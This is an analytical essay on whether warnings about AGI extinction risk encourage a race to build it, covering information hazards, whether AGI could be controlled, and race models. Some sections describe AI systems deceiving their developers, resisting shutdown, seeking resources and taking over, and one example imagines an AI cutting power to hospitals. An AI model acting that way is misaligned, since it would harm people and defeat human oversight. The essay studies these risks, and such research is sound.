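# How existential-risk warnings signal that AGI is worth racing for

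## The claim that warnings about AGI also advertise it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. For years researchers, and more recently the heads of some AI companies, have warned that AGI or its successors could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. People who give these existential-risk warnings mostly want governments and companies to slow down or take more care. But a system able to overpower humanity would have to be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners may mainly notice that power. They may conclude that whoever first builds and controls AGI will gain an advantage, and that they had better be first. If enough of them reach that conclusion, the warnings bring the danger closer by encouraging a race to build AGI.

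*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) uses a short story to show how a warning about AI could lead someone to join the race to build it. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the essay for people who have an audience and want to talk to it about AI risk. In the story, someone wants a friend to care about that risk and has two points to make: (a) AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and (b) building it too fast or too carelessly could be dangerous. The speaker starts with (a) because the friend will not care about (b) without first believing some version of (a). Unfortunately, (a) is also easier to understand. By the end of the conversation the friend believes (a) but has not taken in (b), says that the people or countries they like must get there first, and "runs off to help build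 powerful AI as fast as possible".

Warnings about AI can advertise it even though nobody involved is malicious. Speakers can't easily avoid arguing first that AI is powerful, because the danger makes little sense to someone who thinks of AI as a slightly better autocomplete. Talking only about danger doesn't help much either. Karnofsky observed that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", so a listener can infer AI's power and importance from a vague statement that it threatens the world.

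He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, and that he worried most about people in and around national security. He was well placed to know, but he thought he shouldn't give examples, so outsiders can't check his account.

### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or all humans together, in nearly every domain. In many extinction scenarios, the danger comes from superintelligence, and AGI is the step that leads to it.

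Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, those intentions can belong to a developer, a user, a particular community or society as a whole. So an AI that reliably helped one government subdue all the others would count as aligned with that government.

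Loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against everyone's wishes, including their builders'. Bengio's group describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a nearly identical definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues for a wider definition that includes cases where AI causes so much disruption that humans lose control without any AI gaining it. Misuse is the harm people do with an AI system that works as they want, such as when someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon and gets it.

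A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how a state, a company or even a single employee might get one, traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It also proposes a more concrete test, that the holder must be able, and politically willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. A weapon that kills everyone, including its owner, would destroy all rivals without letting the owner dominate them.

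### Caution and competition

Karnofsky says the friend in the story chose a "competition" frame over a "caution" frame. He had explained both frames at length in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021).

In the caution frame, the main concern is that everyone could lose. Humanity could lose to AI systems with goals of their own, or countries could race one another into war or into a future that a single regime controls permanently. People who think this way want more trust between the major powers, less money going into AI research, and time to work on alignment.

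In the competition frame, the main question is who will build powerful AI first, so it makes sense to push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries or to speed up a laboratory whose leaders seem wise. People in this frame often want to move faster, which is one of the main things people in the caution frame want to avoid, so each side can see the other's best ideas as harmful.

Karnofsky feared that the competition frame would win more people than it deserved, mostly for psychological reasons. He thought people get more worked up about the good guys beating the bad guys than about everybody avoiding a bad outcome with an impersonal cause such as sloppy design, and that they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. He also thought that speeding up a favoured country or company is exciting and often lucrative, and that people easily fear a rival instinctively, while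 misaligned AI sounds like *The Terminator*. He offered no data for these expectations, but surveys and the public record could test them.

He put "serious weight on both frames", competition and caution, and said he was unsure which was more important. He also noted that somebody could accept the caution frame and still want to hurry, so that one country gets a clear enough lead to slow down later and concentrate on safety.

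That last possibility complicates the story he told sixteen months later, in January 2023. In that story, the friend raced because (b) never got through. But a listener who understood (b) perfectly might also race, reasoning that the dangerous thing is coming anyway and careful people should reach it first. A better explanation might have stopped the friend, but it wouldn't necessarily stop this listener.

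Karnofsky thinks the weight each frame deserves depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds powerful AI first will probably get to use it, so it matters a great deal who that is. If it is very hard, the first to build it may just be the first to lose control of it. Specialists disagreed widely about the risk in 2021. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. Someone who heard a warning and concluded that AGI was a prize worth winning could therefore have found some specialists who also thought the risk was low.

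### True ideas and distorted ones

Bostrom had named this kind of problem well before AGI concerned ministers and investors. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads, will hurt people directly or help someone to hurt them. He set aside false information, though it can also do damage. In an explainer, the research group Convergence Analysis stresses that the definition requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe.

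Among Bostrom's subtypes, the attention hazard fits AGI warnings especially well. It arises when someone adds to a risk merely by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and must find out which are worth pursuing. If defenders spend their time discussing viral attacks, the adversary may infer that viral weapons are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to the adversary. Hiding an idea can also backfire, since an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

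Like Bostrom's adversary, a government with a limited research budget has a search problem, and warnings from many experts that AGI is the most dangerous technology in history look like a strong hint about where to spend. But Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm, and a lethal virus serves that purpose even if it is hard to contain. Somebody racing for AGI usually wants power, profit or protection from a rival. An AGI that nobody controls provides none of these for long, so the hint is useful only if the builder can stay in control.

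Large companies already spend billions of dollars on data centres for the next generations of AI, so another warning adds little to what people know about where the money is going. Bostrom would answer that repetition can still draw more attention to a known idea, which is true, but that leaves the size of the effect open. His paper catalogues ways that knowledge can hurt. He said he would not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He allowed that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, but hoped that on balance they reduce the risk.

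Information hazards are risks from true information, but a warning that reaches a minister third-hand may no longer be quite true. Convergence Analysis uses the term "memetic downside risk" for unintended harm from ideas changing as people repeat them. Simpler and more striking versions tend to survive, as do those that are useful or seem useful. Caveats get lost in the retelling, which the philosopher Stefan Schubert had earlier called "hedge drift."

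The group's main example is the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which popularised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate more. The charity always thought this suited a minority of people, but it gained a reputation for telling everyone to do it, which put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

A second example from Convergence Analysis, which the group calls slightly hypothetical, is about AI. A researcher gives careful reasons to worry about AGI, and many newspapers cover it. The most widely shared articles have headlines predicting extinction within twenty years and pictures of the Terminator, and they leave out the researcher's proposals. The group's concern was lost respect for AI safety work, but the same mechanism could easily encourage a race. Suppose the original warning is that AGI could disempower humanity, including whoever builds it, because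 nobody yet knows how to control it. The part about the builder takes the most explaining, so people are likely to drop it first. The warning then becomes that AGI could disempower humanity and, a few retellings later, that AGI is the most powerful weapon ever conceived. That last version also appeals to officials with money to allocate because it suggests something to do.

All this is plausible, but Convergence Analysis conceded that many of its claims were somewhat speculative. It asked for evidence on how often ideas drift in these directions and how often this does harm.

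### Three claims to test

The worry that warnings advertise AGI runs together three separate claims:

1. The danger implies a prize. If AGI could disempower humanity, whoever first built and controlled it would gain a great advantage over everyone else.
2. Audiences draw that inference. People who hear existential-risk warnings come away believing in the prize, or believing in it more strongly than before.
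3. Drawing the inference makes them race harder. They spend more, move faster or take less care than they would have done without the warning.

Whether the danger of AGI implies that it would also be valuable is partly a question of logic and partly one about the technology. Researchers can study what audiences infer from the warnings using survey experiments, market prices and officials' past statements. The effect on racing is the hardest to establish, because governments and companies have many other reasons to build AI, and nobody can observe the same government with and without the warning.

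A race can start even if the prize isn't real, because a minister who wrongly believes in it will fund a programme as readily as one who is right. Whether the prize is real matters more for what a speaker can do about the problem. If it isn't, explaining the danger more fully ought to remove much of the temptation. But even an accurate warning about a real prize advertises it, which makes the warning an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

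Karnofsky's later comments bear on whether warnings make anyone race harder. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview he gave after joining the AI company Anthropic, he said that too many players don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He therefore rejected the idea that everybody in the industry would like to slow down and races only because the others do. Some, he said, might happily take a 10% chance of destroying the world along with a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. He expected only a slight slowdown if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

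He has an interest in this argument because it also serves as a defence of working at Anthropic. His wife cofounded the company and is its president, and 80,000 Hours discloses that he has a big financial stake in its success. If he is right, many racers don't need fear of catastrophe to motivate them, but warnings could still have helped get them started. The friend in his story never took in the risk either, but learned how powerful AI could be from someone who was trying to explain that risk.

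In the 2023 essay, Karnofsky disagreed with the argument that efforts to raise awareness had so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI. He thought that a world without those efforts might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but would have been worse on balance because almost nobody would have known about the major risks or worked on them. He left the full argument for a later piece, and he treats the general question of whether such efforts help as open. *a brief list of ways ai safety efforts could be net negative* quotes him as saying that most things that touch policy at all have "a high chance of being negative".

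## Whether the power to disempower humanity would be power for whoever controls it

In late 2023, a commenter on *We're all in this together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that if AGI is so dangerous, it will seem worth having. The commenter asked how policymakers would react to talk of a superintelligence that can invent nanotechnology in days and depose governments within hours, and wrote, "That sounds like a weapon you had better get immediately." Thane Ruthenis, who was arguing in the same thread for an international ban on AGI, agreed that this was a difficult problem.

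Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI system that could disempower humanity could overcome all organised human resistance.
2. The abilities it would need for that are useful for many other purposes.
3. Somebody could direct the system.

Therefore, whoever directed it would hold overwhelming power over everyone else.

The usual meaning of "power" gives the argument some support. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows earlier writers in using the word for roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money and technologies for computing and for generating energy. If a rogue AI would want something because it is useful for almost any goal, most governments would want it too.

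People who favour racing reason in much the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. On their view, AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems could massively speed up economic and technological progress, which would bring military superiority. As the paper words the assumption, AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage to an actor that successfully controls it while its competitors do not. Both conditions are open to doubt, and so are the other premises.

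### Whether intelligence gives that much power

Some sceptics reject the argument from the start because they doubt that even a superintelligent AI could overcome humanity. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were presumably more intelligent than plants.

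They also point out that AI depends on people to run the mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations it needs. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and try to keep people alive. They expect that automating all of that work would take a long time and that people could intervene at each major step.

The plants show that a species can cause an extinction without being clever, but cleverness might still help. AI's dependence on people is a better objection, though it mostly applies to an AI acting alone. A government in control of a superintelligence would already have miners, engineers and soldiers. So someone could agree with Richards and colleagues, stop worrying about rogue AI, and still think that being the first to have AGI was well worth it.

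Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on the history of general-purpose technologies to give a different reason for doubting that AGI is a prize worth racing for. That work suggests that countries rarely turn such technologies into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. An AI could quickly design a better drone, but a country would still have to manufacture it in large numbers. This objection is strongest in the short term, while robots remain far behind software.

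### Power to destroy and power to rule

The abilities needed to disempower humanity aren't necessarily useful for anything else. Suppose somebody engineered a virus so contagious and lethal that it killed most people. No army could stop it, so in a sense the person who released it would have overcome all organised resistance. But that person couldn't use the virus to collect taxes, win an election or run a country, and might well die of it.

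In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would confer raw power and lower the barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He thinks it matters less whether a rogue AI escapes. If he is right about the barriers, the main beneficiaries might be small groups that can't yet kill millions of people. A state with a nuclear arsenal already can, so it would gain little from another way to do it.

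An AI that took over and stayed in charge would need much broader abilities. If it killed the people who run its power stations, it would have to run the stations itself. It would probably also have to plan years ahead, deceive or persuade people, and invent things faster than its opponents. A government could use all of these abilities, so the premise that such abilities have many uses holds up well for this kind of takeover.

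Humanity might also lose power gradually, without any one system taking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this among five catastrophic risks from AI. In this scenario, each system does what its user intends, but competition pushes people to rely on AI more and more, until human decisions no longer steer society. Every company that hands its purchasing to an AI and every ministry that lets one draft its policies may have a sensible reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people can lose real control while keeping formal control. For example, an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

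Gradual disempowerment can begin long before superintelligence. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, people can lose varying degrees of control through far less capable AI, and situations in which this could happen have existed for a long time. At each step, a company may gain an ordinary commercial advantage by adopting AI before its competitors, but nobody controls the process as a whole. A warning about gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't describe a power that somebody could seize.

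### Whether anyone could direct the system

The most direct objection to the argument is that nobody could control such a system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, makes this objection in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He contends that countries racing for AGI tacitly assume it is "controllable by the state that develops it" and gives power to whichever society has the most of it. He expects AGI to absorb power instead.

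Aguirre has two independent reasons. The more familiar one is that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI care about what people want. Developers can train a system to behave well, but it might follow the rules only while that suits its goals, as a psychopath can. Almost any goal also gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Aguirre compares this to companies that set out to make a profit and end up seeking political power to weaken regulations.

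His other reason would apply even to a loyal AI. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws could require everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern is too slow and limited for "control" to mean much. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle from the study of control systems that, roughly, a controller needs as many ways to act as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

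In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre replaces the fern with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of a growing company, so almost a year passes at the company in what feels to the executive like a week. The essay argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre thinks these requirements are essentially unattainable with superintelligence on the present course, and that the first to build one "would not control or possess it for long if at all".

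The fern analogy is weaker than it looks because people, unlike ferns, can say what they want and notice whether they got it. A president can command a navy without understanding how a submarine's reactor works. Ashby's law doesn't require a controller to track every detail either, since a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without following each molecule of air. If a superintelligence were loyal, its owner might understand almost nothing of what it did and still get most of what he asked for. Rivals would regard that as power. Aguirre himself describes a military commander who sees an AI accomplish what he wants but doesn't understand how it did so.

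So the strength of Aguirre's case depends heavily on whether the AI would be loyal, and he leaves some doubt about that. He thinks AGI could conceivably be made completely obedient, though nobody knows how. He is more confident that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, which he says "approaches a mathematical fact". But he adds in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and he hopes that completely different methods might one day produce a general intelligence with provable safety properties.

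A government might therefore plan to build AGI, keep control of it and stop there. Aguirre expects that competition and AGI's own ability to design better AI would push developers on to superintelligence. He allows that they could hold off if AGI were fairly centralised and its owners felt no pressure to race. A winner with a long lead might be in that position, but one only a month ahead probably wouldn't be.

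Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also deny that the winner would be in control, but their claim is mainly about present methods. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that modern techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, they say, but superintelligence leaves no room for error. They consider AI engineers worse prepared than the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, which they ignored. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it makes no difference whether good or bad people get there first, because an AI doesn't take on its developers' preferences just because they built it.

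The need to succeed the first time is central to their argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that people in this school of thought generally believe that if a superintelligence were switched on before alignment was solved, nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. On this view, a state that lost control would permanently lose the prize, along with everything else.

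Adler stresses in a review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider alignment impossible. A confident official could easily read their warning as describing a hard engineering problem for the best team to solve, and any evidence that control is improving would encourage that reading. A review in Lawfare objects that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives.

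Researchers also haven't settled whether people could control an AI capable of disempowering humanity. A system is corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, despite incentives to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible if it is capable enough to refuse. This uncertainty gives developers little reason to expect that they would control the AI's power, but it doesn't rule that out.

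### Whether the winner would be far enough ahead

Controlling an AGI isn't enough to gain power over rivals whose AI is nearly as capable. The three-premise argument leaves this out because it compares an AI system with humanity as it is now. By the time anyone builds AGI, other countries will probably have powerful AI too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbered levels of capability to illustrate the problem. People who favour racing seem to imagine a level at which an actor's AI lets it dominate anyone even one level behind. But progress might be more continuous. An actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case being first matters much less than being far ahead.

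They doubt that anyone could easily get so far ahead. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. Those behind can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, which is known as distillation, or steal the leader's models. On a five-level security scale, the top level can keep out the best-resourced state attackers. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025, when the two philosophers wrote. The philosophers thought it very unlikely that any quick fix could raise a company to level four or five within a few months.

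The belief that AGI would give whoever controls it decisive power can make that power harder to gain, because a rival that couldn't catch up might attack instead. A government that thinks another country is about to gain permanent control over it has a strong incentive to sabotage that country's AGI project or fire missiles at its data centres. Aguirre thinks this incentive exists whether or not the AGI can be controlled, because a controlled AGI threatens whoever doesn't have it and an uncontrolled one threatens everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states that put their own survival first raises the risk of both a great-power war and loss of control if those states expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage.

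An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, is the most likely way for a small lead to become big enough to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility for the sake of argument. But development would then be faster and less cautious, which makes loss of control more likely. A decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in control, so an intelligence explosion could easily leave nobody with one.

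Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a decisive advantage is still possible despite these arguments. Companies might improve their security with help from AI, for example, and better algorithms might let a leader widen its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the expected benefit of racing only "modestly". In a table of illustrative payoffs, they cut the value of being the only one to race from 4 to 3, the same value each side gets if nobody races.

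A smaller lead might still be worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise that AI would bring substantial benefits even without world domination, but they don't count pursuing those benefits as a race to AGI. They add that losing would be much less frightening, because the losers might catch up and the winner couldn't dominate all of them together.

### What warnings about other dangers reveal

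Many things could kill enormous numbers of people without being worth owning. An asteroid on course for Earth might be more destructive than every weapon ever built, but nobody can direct it, so no country would gain by getting to it first, and warning about it wouldn't alert anyone to an advantage. Ruthenis used this example in the LessWrong thread to argue that China could cooperate on AGI, since its government would believe in an approaching asteroid if shown the evidence.

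Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, accepted that the risk of an asteroid impact was real but considered deflection technology even more dangerous, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Carl Sagan put the chance of needing the technology in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000 and thought misuse was almost certainly likelier, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*

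Deflection technology could be dangerous without being very useful to its owner. On paper, a government could learn of a new weapon from a warning about deflection. During the Cold War, people sometimes called the idea of using an asteroid as a weapon "Ivan's Hammer", according to Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. But an asteroid would be a terrible weapon, because a country with nuclear missiles already has a quicker and more precise way to destroy a city.

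Nuclear weapons are useful to their owners because a bomb normally explodes where and when its owner chooses, and the threat alone can deter an invasion or force a concession. Anyone who warned that a single bomb could destroy a city was also describing an obvious military advantage.

A warning about nuclear winter, by contrast, implies that even a country that attacked without suffering any retaliation would face disaster, because smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world. Aguirre believes that American and Soviet leaders came to understand this towards the end of the Cold War, saw that they were in a "suicide race", and significantly reduced their arsenals as a result. His account is brief and leaves out other causes, such as the Soviet Union's economic troubles. Both countries also kept thousands of warheads, because a weapon can be valuable as a threat even if using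 it would be suicidal.

The features that make pathogens most dangerous also make them hard to use. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attacker can more or less choose the victims, but for the same reason it is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. A highly contagious virus might, but nobody could stop it from spreading to the attacker's own country. A warning about such a virus is useful to someone who wants mass death or hopes to blackmail the world, but it offers very little to a state seeking conquest, unless that state has a vaccine its enemies lack and trusts it to keep working as the virus mutates.

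Climate change is a by-product of activities that people already find profitable, so nobody learns from a climate warning that coal is useful. Burning coal benefits the country that burns it, but no country can aim the resulting drought at an enemy. Gradual disempowerment by AI would be similar, since the harm would come from many useful decisions and no one would control it.

AGI has more possible uses than anything else on this list, and its owner's ability to control it is much less certain than a general's ability to control a bomb. Ruthenis suggested a better comparison, an imaginary device that would crack the planet open if anyone built it. In his example, an industry is racing to finish the device because it believes the device could supply revolutionary amounts of energy. He thought campaigners could plausibly persuade governments to ban it. The trouble with AGI, in his view, is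 that most people don't associate creating "a really smart thing" with accidentally blowing up the planet.

### A prize only on condition of control

A table in the same LessWrong thread shows how much the outcome of building AI depends on whether people can contain it. If they can do so easily and every other country bans AI, a country that secretly builds it can "take the planet". If nobody can contain it, the outcome is "AI chooses" whenever anyone builds it, and the builder does no better than anyone else.

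A warning about loss of control therefore has opposing effects on how a listener sees the prize, because it suggests that AGI would be more powerful but that its builder would be less likely to control it. Suppose an official thinks that AGI has a 50% chance of being powerful enough to dominate the world and that, if it is, its builder has a 90% chance of controlling it. The builder then has a 45% chance of controlling an AGI that powerful. A warning might raise the chance of such power to 90% and lower the chance of control to 40%, which reduces the combined chance to 36%. But if the official takes in only the part about power, like the friend in Karnofsky's story, the combined chance rises to 81%. These numbers are made up, and they leave out rivals' progress and the harm from losing control, which affects whether racing is worthwhile in models of such races.

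Control may also be a matter of degree. The reader who wrote about the weapon later pointed out that people might be able to contain some AI systems but not the most capable ones. Policymakers would then want the strongest system they could contain, partly to defend against systems that had escaped. In the reader's example, building quickly would make sense if uncontrolled systems were only twice as effective as controlled ones, but not if they were a thousand times as effective. Nobody in the thread knew how to estimate the ratio.

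Therefore, if AGI could disempower humanity by means that are also useful for ruling, and if someone could keep control of it while rivals had nothing close, that person would hold overwhelming power. People who warn that nobody could control AGI reject the second condition. A listener who still sees a prize must think they are wrong, or hope to stop at a weaker system that people can control.

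## When a belief in catastrophe deters a race and when it does not

Suppose a government accepts both parts of the warning, that whoever controls AGI will gain a great advantage and that building AGI could cause a catastrophe that kills its own citizens along with everyone else's. If a rival is already racing, whether the government should join depends heavily on how much its own entry would add to the risk.

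### A model of one government's choice

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the rival races alone, and p + d the chance if the government joins. D is the harm a catastrophe would do to the government. If the government joins and no catastrophe happens, it has a chance q of reaching AGI first and winning a prize worth V. Joining costs c whether or not a catastrophe happens. Losing the race counts as zero, so V and D are the gain from winning and the harm from a catastrophe, each compared with letting the rival win.

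A government that stays out can expect −pD. A government that joins can expect (1 − p − d)qV − (p + d)D − c. The difference between them is

gain from joining = (1 − p − d)qV − dD − c

Most of the expected harm from the catastrophe doesn't affect the government's choice, because it faces pD whether or not it races. Only dD, the expected harm from the risk that the government itself adds, counts against racing. If d is zero, even a catastrophe a million times worse wouldn't make staying out any more attractive.

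For a worked example, let q be 0.5, c be 5 and D be 1,000.

| What the government believes | V | p | d | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its view before any warning | 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 32 |
| Catastrophe is likelier | 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 24.5 |
| Catastrophe is likelier and the prize is bigger | 300 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 103.5 |
| Catastrophe is likelier, largely if it joins | 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −122.5 |
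| Catastrophe is likelier, largely if it joins, and the prize is bigger | 300 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −57.5 |

Before any warning, the government joins the race. If the warning quadruples the chance of catastrophe it expects, it still joins, and its gain from racing falls slightly only because a catastrophe would spoil the prize. If the warning also triples the prize, the government becomes much keener to race than before, even though it now thinks a catastrophe is four times as likely. It stays out only if it believes that its own racing adds a lot of risk. With the bigger prize, that added risk, d, would have to be above 10 percentage points.

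The size of the catastrophe matters once d is above zero. In the first row of the table, raising D from 1,000 to 4,200 eliminates the gain even though joining adds only one percentage point of risk. So an official who thinks extinction is vastly worse than defeat might refuse to add even a small risk. D is small for an official who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, so that official has much less reason to hold back.

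A warning could also raise q. If the government in the first row had a 5% chance of winning instead of 50%, it would lose about 10 by joining. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that governments' incentives could change suddenly once researchers know which engineering problems remain before AGI, because spending more would then speed up progress. They point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. A government warned that AGI is a few years and a few very large data centres away could infer that it should spend money on data centres.

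The hardest number to estimate is d. It is close to zero if the rival will soon build an equally dangerous AGI whatever anyone else does. It is negative if the government would be more careful than the rival and might build AGI first. But it could be large if competition makes both sides less careful, or if every additional project adds its own risk of catastrophe. If each of two projects has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 36%, so the second project adds 16 percentage points. Claims of progress on alignment can affect both p and d.

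### Cutting corners to win

Much of the formal work on AI races starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

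Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so a team that cuts corners raises that risk if it wins. To decide how much to cut, it has to compare disaster with defeat. Armstrong and his coauthors give a team's own success a value of 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's success 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the small model, V is e and D is 1 − e, so greater enmity makes the prize bigger and the catastrophe relatively less frightening.

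If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, both teams take every precaution. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

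In this model, fear of disaster restrains teams, but less so if they also dread losing. A warning that AGI would let a rival permanently dominate everyone else is likely to raise enmity between teams, so it could lead them to take fewer precautions. The model can't show whether a warning would keep any team out of the race, because every team has to take part.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

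*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives the most pessimistic account of whether fear of catastrophe can deter a race. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. More time for safety research raises the chance π that the AGI is aligned, with diminishing returns. The first player to deploy becomes the leader, pays a cost I and ends the race. If the AGI is aligned, the leader gets most of its value V and the follower gets a share S, which Tan expects to be about zero. If the AGI is misaligned, both players lose D.

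Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include −(1 − π)D, so this term cancels out of the comparison and the size of the catastrophe, D, doesn't affect the decision. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The players deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. If neither country fires, both survive, so a country that holds back avoids the catastrophe, and the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, holding back does not protect the follower, who suffers as much as the leader if the leader's AGI is misaligned.

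A player who compared deploying AGI with a world where nobody deployed it would be much more cautious, waiting until V passed (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 5, D is 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. The players deploy once AGI is worth more than 6.25, although the risk is worth taking only above 256.25. If AGI is worth 100, a player expects −125 from deploying and −200 from letting the rival deploy, so it deploys. If D doubles to 2,000, the upper threshold rises to 506.25 while the lower one stays at 6.25, so the suicide region between them widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

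In Tan's basic model, fear of catastrophe neither speeds up nor slows the race. Players deploy at the same point however bad a catastrophe would be, though a worse one makes more of those deployments not worth the risk. Tan thinks the model fits events in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China raced harder while experts warned of catastrophe. These events are weak evidence for the model, since AI was also becoming more useful and attracting more money.

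### The saviour premium and warning shots

A worse catastrophe does speed up the race in Tan's model if each player thinks it is the safer one. The advantage of leading then grows by

D(π_self − π_rival)

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own AGI has an 85% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 80%, the premium is 50 when D is 1,000 and 100 when D is 2,000. In the small model, this player has a negative d. Tan attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has justified racing partly by the danger of leaving AGI to someone else. People in this position may race harder the more seriously they take the warning. Two players can also both believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right.

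Tan expects a limited disaster, or "warning shot", to change little, although many people hope it would persuade countries to cooperate. One of Tan's examples is an AI that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Tan reasons that such an event would make the players raise their estimates of D, which cancels out. If they also thought themselves safer than their rivals, they would race harder.

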